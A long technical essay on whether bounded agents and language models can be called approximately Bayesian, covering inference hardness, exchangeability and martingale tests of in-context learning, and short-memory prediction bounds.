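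The philosopher Andy Clark offers the more specific proposal that hierarchical predictive coding makes Bayesian inference tractable in the brain. On this theory, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and corrects itself when the prediction fails. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, object that the theory places no firm limits on the causal models that the brain can represent. Without limits, they argue, a fast heuristic can get stuck on an explanation arbitrarily far from the best one, while a method with guaranteed accuracy will sometimes take too long. Very simple causal models would avoid both problems, but they seem too simple for working out what someone else intends, so Blokpoel and colleagues expect the answer to lie between these and unrestricted models. They think the brain could conceivably have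 evolved the right constraints, since the world's statistics do not seem arbitrarily complex, but nobody has yet identified those constraints.

Restricting the inputs need not restrict what the agent can represent. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) argues that looking for a tractable modelling language is unpromising, because any language that can express all logical formulas of a simple standard form can also express hard problems. It recommends the approach of practical satisfiability solvers, which accept any formula but finish quickly only on some. Its own inference algorithm is efficient on a clearly defined set of problems, but one cannot tell in advance how much computation a given problem will take. An agent with a rich model of the world can therefore infer quickly in many situations, but is not guaranteed to do so in all of them.

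Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's argument seems valid, but it does not show that the problems people face are among the hard ones. It therefore leaves the Bayesian account of the mind incomplete rather than refuted.

### Restrictions that help

Kwisthout (2016) surveys which features of a problem make approximation tractable if they stay within bounds. The table below lists some of the main results. In the table, "tractable" means that a randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time once the listed features and the permitted error are fixed.

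| Restriction | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence (marginal probabilities) | Tractable | Intractable |
| Few observed variables and few direct influences on each variable | Intractable | Intractable |
| Evidence that was not too improbable beforehand | Tractable | Open question |
| Few observed variables, and limits on how far other variables can shift the relevant probabilities | Tractable | Tractable |

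Only the fair-coin world meets the condition on the evidence. An agent can simulate the world repeatedly, discard the runs that disagree with what it has seen, and count heads in the rest. The number of runs it needs is inversely proportional to the probability of the evidence. With the fair coin, the light comes on in at least half of the runs, so the agent discards at most half. With the rare coin and a 100-variable formula that has no solution, the light would come on about once in 10^60 runs.

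Simulating outcomes and keeping those that match the evidence works better for a single observation than for filtering. Even if each observation has a probability of one half, a particular history of 100 observations has a probability of 2^−100. Almost no simulated histories would match it, so the method is infeasible even though none of the observations was unusual. Filtering a long sequence efficiently requires further structure, such as independence between parts of the world.

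The last condition in the table concerns extreme probabilities. For each value of a variable, the relevant ratio is between the highest and lowest probabilities that the value can have as the variable's direct influences change. An alarm that sounds with probability 0.8 on a faulty machine and 0.2 on a sound one has a ratio of 4. The light in the coin worlds is either certain or impossible given the assignment and the coin, so its ratio is infinite. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) traces the hardness of approximation with a single observed variable to extreme probabilities of this kind, and gives an efficient algorithm for networks without them. Huggins concludes that determinism causes the difficulty, and that inference is tractable as long as the variables are really random.

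That lesson is too optimistic for filtering, because the guarantee also requires the number of observed variables to stay small. Suppose an agent simulates hidden states and weights each one by how well it fits the observations. A single alarm with a ratio of 4 can make one state's weight four times another's. After ten alarms, the weights can differ by a factor of about a million, and the agent's sample may miss the few states with large weights. Many noisy observations can therefore be as informative together as one precise observation. Kwisthout reports that if the number of observations has no limit, approximation is NP-hard again for every ratio above 1, however noisy the variables are.

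This effect occurs on typical histories of the pseudorandom generator. Suppose a noisy sensor flips each bit independently with probability 0.1. The exact filter still identifies the seed eventually, and then predicts each bit with 90% confidence. Its expected loss over a million observations is about 469,000 bits, nearly all of it due to the noise. An efficient predictor still loses close to a million bits, because adding independent noise to pseudorandom bits cannot make them easier to tell from random ones.

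Restricting a network's shape can also fail to make inference tractable. Small treewidth is enough to do so if every variable is discrete with few values, but *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that this does not hold for models that mix discrete and continuous Gaussian variables. Even if at most one path connects any two variables in such a model, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below one half unless P = NP. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

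Whether a restriction helps also depends on the question the agent is trying to answer. Keeping all probabilities away from zero makes it possible to approximate some conditional probabilities efficiently, but Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi show in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or approximating the most probable explanation remains NP-hard.

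Some conditions that make approximation tractable are hard to check. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, developed a simulation method whose running time varies with how strongly the variables depend on one another given the evidence. Kwisthout notes that measuring this dependence normally requires the probabilities the method is supposed to estimate. An agent could therefore face a tractable problem without being able to verify that it is tractable.

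### What a claim of approximation must specify

An agent in the rare-coin world that forecasts tails with certainty, whatever it sees, has an average absolute error of 2^(−2*n*), the prior probability of heads. For a 100-variable formula, that is less than 10^−60, far smaller than any practical standard would require. But if the light comes on and the formula has no solution, the agent's error is 1, the largest possible. Its expected log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to heads, which can happen. If the coin is fair, the same agent's average absolute error is one half.

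The claim that this agent is "approximately Bayesian" is therefore neither true nor false until one specifies the models, the histories and the error measure. The models include the reference model and the worlds in which the agent has to do well. The histories might be all possible ones or only the likely ones. The error might be absolute or relative, in a belief or in a forecast, at one step or over a whole sequence. For example, an engineer could test the claim that an agent's forecasts for a row of weakly interacting machines differ from the exact filter's by at most 0.01 in total variation distance, averaged over the histories the machines produce.

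## Every predictor is exactly Bayesian for some model

The hardness results assume that the reference model is fixed before anyone looks at the agent. If the model can be chosen afterwards, the difficulty disappears, because every rule for predicting the next observation is exactly Bayesian for some model, including rules that ignore the evidence or respond to it in the wrong direction.

To build the model, take the rule's forecasts and multiply them together. If the rule gives observation *o*ₜ the probability *q*(*o*ₜ | *o*₁…*o*ₜ₋₁) after the earlier observations, the probability of a whole sequence is

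$$P(o_1,\dots,o_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}q(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a standard result in probability theory, guarantees that exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences agrees with all these products. Now let the hidden state be the entire sequence of observations still to come. At each step the world emits the first item and deletes it from the front of the list. This is a hidden Markov model, though one with infinitely many states, and *P* is its prior. A Bayesian in this world crosses out every sequence that disagrees with the observations so far and rescales the rest. Its next forecast is

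$$\frac{P(o_1,\dots,o_{n+1})}{P(o_1,\dots,o_n)}=q(o_{n+1}\mid o_1,\dots,o_n)$$

which is the forecast the rule gave in the first place.

A gambler may think that a coin that has just landed heads is due to land tails. Suppose the gambler gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, and gives a repeat of the previous result a probability of 0.4 on every later toss. Two heads in a row then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and heads followed by tails has a probability of 0.3. Conditioning on a first head gives a second head a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, which matches the gambler's forecast. The gambler is therefore an exact Bayesian for a world in which successive tosses have a correlation of −0.2. On a real, fair coin, these forecasts lose about 0.029 bits per toss compared with always forecasting 0.5, but one can attribute the whole loss to the gambler's prior rather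 than to the updating.

A bounded agent is therefore exactly Bayesian for some model without extra computation, since its own forecasting rule already carries out the update. For example, a predictor that gives every bit of a pseudorandom generator's output a probability of one half is exactly Bayesian for a model of fair coin tosses. Any agent whose forecasts are probabilities meets this standard. A fault in a machine explains why its alarm keeps sounding, but the hidden state in this construction explains nothing, because it is just the list of future alarms.

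An agent that makes more than one kind of forecast can still contradict itself. After a head, the gambler's one-step forecasts imply that the toss after next will be heads with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. A gambler who also forecast heads with probability 0.4 for that toss would not be Bayesian for any model.

### Reading beliefs into a mechanism

The mechanistic reading has a similar problem. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues required that the beliefs an interpretation assigns to a machine's internal states follow Bayes' rule. When the sets of states and inputs are finite, this means that whenever the machine can move from state *y* to state *y′* on input *s*,

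$$\psi(s,h'\mid y)=\psi(s\mid y)\,\psi(h'\mid y')$$

The left side is the probability, according to the belief at *y*, that the next input is *s* and the next hidden state is *h′*. If ψ(*s* | *y*) is positive, dividing both sides by it shows that the belief at *y′* must be the Bayesian posterior. If it is zero, both sides are zero and any belief at *y′* satisfies the equation.

Every machine satisfies the equation for a trivial model with only one hidden state, because there is nothing to learn. A finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. The equation depends only on which transitions can happen, not on how likely they are. If every input can take the machine from any state to any other, all its states must carry the same belief.

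This makes the exact consistency condition oddly sensitive to noise. Suppose a memory cell records whether the last alarm sounded, but stores the wrong value one time in a billion. Every transition is possible, so the cell has only trivial interpretations. A cell that never makes errors has far too many. We can assign a forecast of 0.9 to the state "alarm" and 0.3 to the state "silence", apply the construction from the gambler's case to each, and obtain beliefs about future alarms that satisfy the equation. Any other two numbers would also work, so the condition barely constrains the cell's beliefs.

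Some interpretations are more natural than others. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts two kinds of observation, which can be interpreted as estimating the bias of a coin. A machine that stores only the difference between the two counts can be interpreted as deciding between two particular biases. Neither interpretation depends on the real environment, so the beliefs may be consistent but wrong. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* extends the approach to goals and actions, where even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the hidden state.

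### Goals and limited memory

Every system can also be interpreted as acting on beliefs to achieve a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) attributes to a system an imagined environment with a success signal that the system cannot see. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success. Every system has a permissible attribution. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, all behaviour is equally good.

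For any deterministic system, one can go further and find an attribution under which its behaviour is the only optimal one: the system "believes" that any other action would immediately ruin its chances. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent, and they list the lack of any way to rank attributions as a limitation of their framework. (Statisticians' complete class theorems, which say roughly that every undominated decision rule is optimal for some prior, raise a related question about decisions.)

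If the agent has no cognitive limits, the attributed beliefs can always update in a nearly Bayesian way. Oddly, the agent must condition on not having succeeded yet, as well as on what it has observed. Suppose an agent's first step either succeeds with probability 0.9 and puts it in environment X, or fails and puts it in Y, and the agent cannot tell which happened. It should act as though it were in Y, because in X it has already achieved its goal.

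Even this form of updating can fail when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, the driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions, but cannot remember whether the first has already gone by. Always turning and never turning both fail. Turning with probability one half succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. After the driver passes the first junction, the updated problem has only one junction left and the best policy is to turn for certain, but the driver still turns only half the time. The behaviour that was optimal for the original problem, given the memory limit, is therefore no longer optimal for the updated one.

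McGregor and colleagues prove that consistent updating still holds if the permitted policies include every way of switching from one permitted policy to another after a particular history. A memory limit can rule out such switches, since the agent has to remember the history to switch. A description in terms of goals and beliefs may therefore not carry over from one step to the next for agents with limited memory, and these are the agents for which one would want an approximate version of the thesis.

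### Choosing the model first

The most direct remedy is to fix the reference model before examining the agent. Mikulik and colleagues did this when they compared networks against known Bayesian solutions. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, with what they call Bayes-filtered transformers. The experimenters draw a hidden task from a prior, generate a sequence from that task, and train a transformer on many such sequences to predict the next symbol. Because the prior is known, the network's forecasts can be compared with a definite Bayesian forecast. By this standard, the gambler's forecast for a fair coin is wrong by 0.1 on every toss after the first.

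Fixing the model brings back the hardness results for rich worlds and requires someone to know the right model. Nobody has written down a prior for the text of the internet, or for the expectations people bring to a conversation. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) estimates a trained network's implicit prior from the sequences it generates, but choosing a prior to fit the agent restores some of the freedom that fixing the model removed.

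### How far the model has to bend

Numerical analysts often judge an algorithm by its backward error instead of the distance between its answer and the true one. The backward error is the smallest change to the problem that would make the algorithm's answer exactly right. We can judge an approximate Bayesian agent the same way, by how much we would have to change the reference model for the agent to be exactly Bayesian.

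Scientists use approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) methods when they can simulate a model but cannot calculate its likelihoods. The basic method repeatedly draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and keeps the value if the simulated data lie within a tolerance of the real data. In *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, Wilkinson (2008) proved that the kept values follow the exact posterior for a slightly different model, in which the observation equals the simulator's output plus an independent error, uniformly distributed within the tolerance. This is because the probability of keeping a parameter value is the probability that the simulated data land within the tolerance, which is proportional to the likelihood of the real data in the altered model.

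Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, and it lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The exact posterior probability that it is the 0.8 coin is 0.632. With a tolerance of one, the method keeps every simulation with 6, 7 or 8 heads and gives 0.618. That is the exact posterior for someone who was told the count was 7 by a witness whose report is equally likely to be one too low, correct, or one too high. With a tolerance of two, the method gives 0.588, and with a tolerance of seven or more it keeps every simulation and returns the prior, 0.5.

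The altered model need not be worse than the original, because real measurements contain errors. The sharp cut-off assumes uniform errors, which is usually a poor description because it rules out any error larger than the tolerance. Wilkinson shows how to replace the cut-off with a probability of acceptance that matches the errors a scientist expects. The theorem covers only the distribution from which the method draws. A finite number of draws still adds sampling error, and a tight tolerance means rejecting most simulations.

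Backward error means little unless we limit how much the model can be altered, since the universal construction supplies some altered model for every predictor. Setting that limit requires a measure of the distance between models, and different measures can give very different results. For example, changing the chance of a repeat from 0.5 to 0.4 turns a fair coin into the gambler's world. The change in this parameter is small, but over thousands of tosses the total variation distance between the two distributions over sequences is close to 1.

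A small change to the model also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In the example of the machine and its alarm, a predictor that always skips the transition step is exact for a machine that never changes condition. The only difference between the two models is that the probability of staying in the same condition rises from 0.9 to 1. After ten alarms and then ten silences, this predictor is back to even odds and gives an alarm probability 0.5, while the exact filter gives it about 0.28. The predictor weighs the old alarms as heavily as the recent silences, whereas the filter has largely discounted them.

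### Conditions that hold for a whole class of models

A middle course is to fix a class of models without choosing one of them. The best-known class consists of independent observations with an unknown but constant distribution, such as tosses of a coin whose bias the observer does not know. Its members share a property called exchangeability: the probability of a sequence depends on how often each result occurs and not on the order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. If an infinite sequence of heads and tails is exchangeable, then for some prior π over the bias θ, the probability of any particular sequence of *n* tosses with *k* heads is

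$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,\pi(d\theta)$$

So a predictor behaves like a Bayesian with an unknown coin exactly when the product of its forecasts for a sequence doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes, which can be checked without knowing the prior. The gambler gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.12 and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.18, so no prior over the coin's bias could produce these forecasts. The gambler also lowers the probability of heads after seeing a head. Someone uncertain only about the bias would never do this, because a head is evidence for coins that favour heads.

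The sequence must be able to continue forever. If someone deals from a shuffled pack of three red and three black cards, the sequence of colours is exchangeable, and after a first red card the chance of another is 2/5, the same 0.4 that the gambler gives. This negative correlation is possible because the pack runs out.

Whether a predictor passes also depends on how wide the class is. Baker and colleagues study a second, larger class in which each observation may depend on the previous one and the unknown quantity is a table of transition probabilities. The gambler belongs to this class because the gambler's predictions match those of a Bayesian who is certain that the chance of a repeat is 0.4.

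A Bayesian's current probability for a fixed event must also equal the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property. It holds because an agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the converse, that some signal could produce any distribution of later beliefs that averages to the prior. A jump from 0.5 to 0.9 is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning if the observer does not know what signal the agent received. But if an agent at 0.5 expects to move to either 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, its average later belief is 0.6, which no signal could justify.

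For exchangeable observations, the forecasts form a martingale, so the next toss must have the same probability of heads as any later toss. The table below applies both conditions to four predictors. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which is the Bayesian forecast if every bias is equally likely at the start. In the last row, an alarm counts as heads and a silence as tails.

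| Predictor | Probability of heads, heads, tails | Probability of heads, tails, heads | After a first head: forecast of heads on toss 2 | After a first head: forecast of heads on toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Always one half | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gambler | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Exact filter for the machine | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.644 | 0.615 |

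The exact filter is fully Bayesian, but it fails both tests because the machine's condition changes over time, so an alarm now is weaker evidence about later steps than about the next one. A predictor that fails the tests cannot be doing Bayesian updating about a fixed unknown quantity, but it may be doing so about a changing one. A predictor that always forecasts one half passes both tests, because it matches a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair and so never learns. Excluding this predictor requires a prior that spreads over all possible biases, which forces the forecasts towards the observed frequencies as data accumulate.

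### Testing language models

These conditions let researchers test language models whose priors are unknown. Most of the work concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. Several researchers had proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea on six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. They had the models continue sequences of independent observations. If the models were Bayesian about a fixed unknown distribution, the later parts of a continuation should have had the same average as the earlier parts.

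In one experiment, the models saw 50 simulated coin tosses with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When they continued the sequence for 25 tosses, most stayed within the range that a reference Bayesian would produce, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models left that range more often. With 100 numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the reference in the continuations that Falck and colleagues highlight, and GPT-3.5 did so in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a written version of the task about invented patients who had or lacked a symptom and a disease.

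Replacing the reference's uniform prior on the coin's bias with one that strongly favoured low values moved the boundaries of the acceptable range by only about 0.0001. Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate as they saw more tosses, a test that a dogmatic predictor would fail. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 learned more slowly than a Bayesian would, while Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

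Falck and colleagues rightly conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis they state, that in-context learning is Bayesian for exchangeable data. But language models are trained on many lists whose pattern changes halfway through, and a model that gave some probability to such a change could drift for the same reason as the machine's filter. The researchers partly allow for this by keeping the continuations short and removing outliers, noting that even a small chance of leaving the task at each step adds up over a long continuation.

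Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to multiple-choice questions, where they could read each answer's exact probability from the model instead of estimating it from samples. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Drift shrank when the prompt began with a few answers the model had given independently, and shrank further after Kim and colleagues trained the models to make their early forecasts match their later ones.

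More stable predictions were not always better. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, 50% when it answered repeatedly without the starting answers, and 78% again with five of them. But with those five answers, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of Bayesian inference. For example, a model that always gave every option the same probability would have no drift.

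*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model's belief about a fixed question changes as it reasons in writing. A second model rated how confident the text was at each stage, and the score is the slope of a regression of the change in belief on the starting belief. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 0.8 moves upwards by 0.05 more, on average, than one starting at 0.3. Across six models, three kinds of question and three prompts, 51 of 54 slopes were positive, so the models tended to become more convinced of whatever they initially believed. The slopes averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

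Random errors in the ratings of the starting belief would push the slope down, so they cannot explain the positive slopes. A better objection is that the martingale property holds on average under the reasoner's own probabilities, whereas He and colleagues average over real questions. A Bayesian whose first impressions were too cautious would also tend to move further in the direction it already leaned. However, the experiment measures the effect of the models' own reasoning, not of new external evidence, and an exact Bayesian would not change its mind at all from reasoning alone. The slopes therefore describe how a bounded reasoner settles on an opinion. In forecasting, slopes further from zero went with less accurate predictions.

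*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the evidence that language models often violate these conditions, and proposes leaving the models as they are and putting explicit Bayesian updating into the software that coordinates them. All these experiments used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results may not hold for those.

A failed test also doesn't show how much the failure worsens the forecasts. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers react to the order of examples and measure the effect in log loss. They prove that, for a randomly chosen order, the expected KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast equals the divergence that remains after averaging the model's forecasts over all orders, plus the extra divergence from using just one order. Suppose the Bayesian forecast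 is 0.6 and the model gives 0.7 for one order of the examples and 0.5 for the other. The averaged forecast matches the Bayesian one. Using a single order adds only about 0.03 bits to the expected log loss, even though a difference of 0.2 between two orders of the same data is a glaring violation of exchangeability.

After 256 observations, the forecasts of Qwen2.5 7B were 0.020 bits from the Bayesian ones for a two-way choice and 0.039 bits for a four-way choice. Both distances were roughly half as large for the 14B model. (Chlon and colleagues mixed in 1% of a uniform forecast to rule out infinite losses.) But after that many observations, Bayesian forecasts are almost the same as the observed frequencies, so a forecast close to one is also close to the other. The comparison is more informative with few examples, when forecasting from the observed frequencies gives zero probability to any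 outcome that has not yet occurred. In that case, the models' forecasts were clearly closer to the Bayesian ones.

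## Closeness of predictions at each step

If we fix the reference model before examining the agent, the simplest way to relax the exact thesis is to allow small errors in the forecasts. An agent is then approximately Bayesian if its distribution for the next observation is within a small divergence ε of the exact filter's. If ε is 0.01 bits, for example, the predictor that skips the transition step passes after a first alarm, and the constant forecast of one half fails.

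An agent makes many forecasts, so the standard also has to specify which of them must be accurate. Average closeness requires the divergence to be below ε on average over all steps and histories, with each history weighted by its probability. Worst-step closeness requires the average over histories to be below ε at every time step. Worst-history closeness requires the divergence to be below ε after every possible history, however improbable. Worst-history closeness implies worst-step closeness, which implies average closeness.

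Researchers nearly always measure an average. A predictor's log loss over a long test sequence estimates its average divergence from the exact filter plus the exact filter's own log loss. That second term is the same for every predictor, so log loss ranks predictors correctly even if nobody can compute the exact filter.

### A short memory is enough on average

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that an agent can achieve average closeness while forgetting nearly everything it has seen. The theorem concerns a predictor that uses only the last ℓ observations and gives the true probabilities of the next observation given those ℓ.

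Let *I* be the mutual information between past and future, which is how much knowing the whole past reduces the expected log loss on the whole future. By the theorem, the window predictor's average KL divergence from the exact filter is at most *I*/ℓ, where ℓ is the window length. A window of *I*/ε observations is therefore enough to keep this average at or below ε.

The proof is short. Imagine a forecaster who knows the process but loses all memory at some moment, and remembers everything from then on.

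1. The forecaster's expected extra log loss, compared with someone who remembers the whole past, adds up to exactly *I* over all later steps. This is the chain rule for mutual information. (*I* is also known as excess entropy, and *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) describes it as "the cost of amnesia".)
2. The expected extra loss is never negative at any step, so over the first ℓ steps it adds up to at most *I*.
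3. At each of those ℓ steps, the window predictor sees everything the forecaster has seen since losing their memory, and at least one earlier observation as well. More information cannot raise the expected log loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities, so the window predictor's extra loss over the ℓ steps is also at most *I*, or *I*/ℓ per step.
4. The same argument applies to every block of ℓ steps, so the bound holds for the whole sequence.

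Intuitively, if the forecaster predicts much worse than the exact filter, the next observation must contain information about the forgotten past. There are only *I* bits to recover, so the bad predictions cannot continue for long.

In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so the mutual information *I* between past and future observations is at most the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 hidden states, *I* is at most 10 bits, and a window of 100 observations keeps the average error to at most 0.1 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is then at most 0.19.

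The bound does not depend on how long the process retains information. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats one fixed string of bits forever. The next bit always depends on the current position in the string, but a short window of recent bits is usually enough to identify that position. If the string has 1,024 random bits, the probability that any other given position matches the last 20 bits is about one in a million.

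The guarantee is often pessimistic. For stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* shows that the average error never increases as the window gets longer, and that the errors for all window lengths, starting from zero, add up to *I*. For predictions of the machine's alarm, the long-run average error is 0.09 bits with no memory, 0.03 bits when the predictor remembers the last observation, and 0.01 bits when it remembers the last two. The sum over all window lengths is about 0.14 bits, so the theorem guarantees only that the average error for a window of two is at most 0.07 bits.

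### Passing without tracking a hidden state

The predictor that remembers two observations needs only a table of four numbers. It gives an alarm at the next step a probability of 0.701 after two alarms, 0.540 after a silence and then an alarm, 0.460 after an alarm and then a silence, and 0.299 after two silences. Someone could fill in this table by counting how often an alarm followed each pair in a long record, without knowing that there is a machine or that it can be faulty.

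Each of these four numbers is a Bayesian forecast given only the last two observations, but the predictor does not get from one to the next by Bayes' rule. After two alarms, its forecast corresponds to a probability of 0.835 that there is a fault. Updating that probability on a silence would give a forecast of 0.528, but the table gives 0.460 because the first alarm has dropped out of the window. The predictor also gives 0.299 after any two silences, whereas the exact filter gives 0.392 if ten alarms came before them and 0.277 if ten silences did.

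Average closeness therefore does not show that an agent updates beliefs, because a long enough window passes for any ε above zero. The standard still excludes some forecasts, such as a constant one half, which fails for any ε below 0.09 bits.

### What a window costs

A long window can require an enormous table. With two possible observations and a window of 100, the table has 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. With 50,000 possible observations, roughly the vocabulary of a language model, the table has about 10^470 rows. With only 1,024 hidden states, the exact filter would require far fewer computational resources than the table.

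For worlds with many interacting parts, the theorem limits how many past observations an agent needs to remember, but not how much it needs to compute. A factory with 30 machines has 2^30 hidden states, so *I* is at most 30 bits, and 300 observations are enough for an average error of 0.1 bits. But if each observation is a single alarm or silence, the table has about 10^90 rows. Computing each forecast from the window when it is needed would avoid storing the table, but would require summing over the hidden states again.

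The pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed shows that this obstacle can be unavoidable. Its past and future share at most 256 bits, so some predictor that uses only the last 2,560 bits has an average error of at most 0.1 bits. But if pseudorandom generators exist, every efficient predictor is almost one bit per step from the exact filter, so efficient predictors can't be close on average in every world with a short description.

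Sharan and colleagues also proved that the window length in their theorem is close to optimal. For any ε below one quarter and any sufficiently large *n*, some hidden Markov model with *n* states requires a window of at least a constant times (log *n*)/ε, even with unlimited computation.

Their simplest construction emits random bits and later repeats some of them. Suppose each cycle has 90 random bits followed by a copy of the first ten, and the predictor knows its place in the cycle. If its window is shorter than 90 bits, the window never contains the original of the bit being copied, so the predictor loses ten bits per cycle, or 0.1 per step. The past and future share nine bits of information on average, so the theorem's bound for a window of 89 is 9/89, or about 0.101 bits per step, just above the true error.

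If an agent has to learn the process from its observations, the obvious method is to count what followed each window in the past, but this takes an amount of data exponential in the window length. (Sharan and colleagues bound the total variation distance for this method because the KL divergence can be infinite.) With unlimited computation, the agent would need only a number of observations polynomial in the number of hidden states and possible observations.

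Sharan and colleagues proved that efficient learners cannot avoid the exponential data requirement in general, under an unproven assumption about logical puzzles. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish random constraints from constraints with a hidden solution unless it sees a very large number of them. In their construction, the process emits random symbols and then several bits computed from those symbols and a secret assignment. The proof needs several computed bits because, with only one, a predictor could ignore it and still be nearly optimal on average. For processes with only two possible observations, they prove a similar but slightly weaker result. It relies on another unproven assumption, that it is hard to learn which bits in a string determine its odd-or-even label when some labels are wrong.

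When there are few hidden states and possible observations, other methods learn much faster than counting windows. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, found that the lowest achievable KL divergence after *T* observations is proportional to (log *T*)/*T*, whereas the best earlier bound, which came from short windows, shrinks only as 1/log *T*. After a million observations, these are about 0.00001 and 0.07, ignoring constants. Their predictor averages over possible sequences of hidden states, and its running time is polynomial in *T*, with an exponent that grows with the numbers of states and possible observations. For larger models, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no polynomial-time learner can reduce the error to zero in general. When states and possible observations are few, how fast an agent learns may therefore be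 better evidence about its method than its eventual accuracy.

### Rare failures and good averages

Suppose an agent sees a random bit at the first step. Every thousandth observation afterwards repeats that bit, and all the others are fair coin tosses. The exact filter retains the bit and predicts each repetition with certainty. An agent that retains only the last 100 observations has always forgotten the bit before it is repeated, so it gives the right answer a probability of one half. Its log loss at each repetition is therefore one bit (0.69 nats) higher than the exact filter's, but averaged over all steps the difference is only 0.001 bits, or about 0.0007 nats.

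The agent is an excellent approximation by this measure, although it fails at every step where its memory matters. A second agent remembers the bit but always gives heads a probability of 0.519 in the fair coin tosses. It has the same average error, but its mistakes are all trivial.

An average error of 0.001 bits guarantees that at most one forecast in a thousand is off by a bit or more. The forgetful agent makes errors this large exactly that often. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the forecasts are for. Sharan and colleagues consider average error a meaningful measure for financial prediction and for low-level language tasks such as reading scanned text. For tasks that depend on long-range structure, they suggest reading their theorem as a negative result about average error.

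In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used large language models to estimate how much information two adjacent blocks of text share. In old books and Wikipedia, the amount grew as a power of the block length across thousands of tokens, so *I* has no obvious upper limit for text. The theorem's proof still works if *I* counts only the information that the past shares with the next ℓ observations, but the bound then falls more slowly as the window grows. For example, if the shared information grows as the square root of the length, halving the bound requires a window four times as long.

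Most individual tokens are nevertheless easy to predict from the text just before them. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models progressively more of the text before the next token, using passages of up to 7,000 tokens. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for the model to pick the right token confidently. They included only cases that the model got right with the full text, which may have favoured easy tokens. Matching the model's whole distribution, not just its top choice, took more context, and under a strict threshold some cases needed nearly all of it.

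Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, showed that the choice of which tokens to average over matters when comparing models. Across a range of models, perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) on government reports had almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a set of tasks involving long documents. They then selected the tokens that a strong model predicted much better with the full text than with a short extract, which were fewer than 10% of the total. Perplexity on these tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96 with the LongBench scores, so models with lower perplexity on them tended to score higher.

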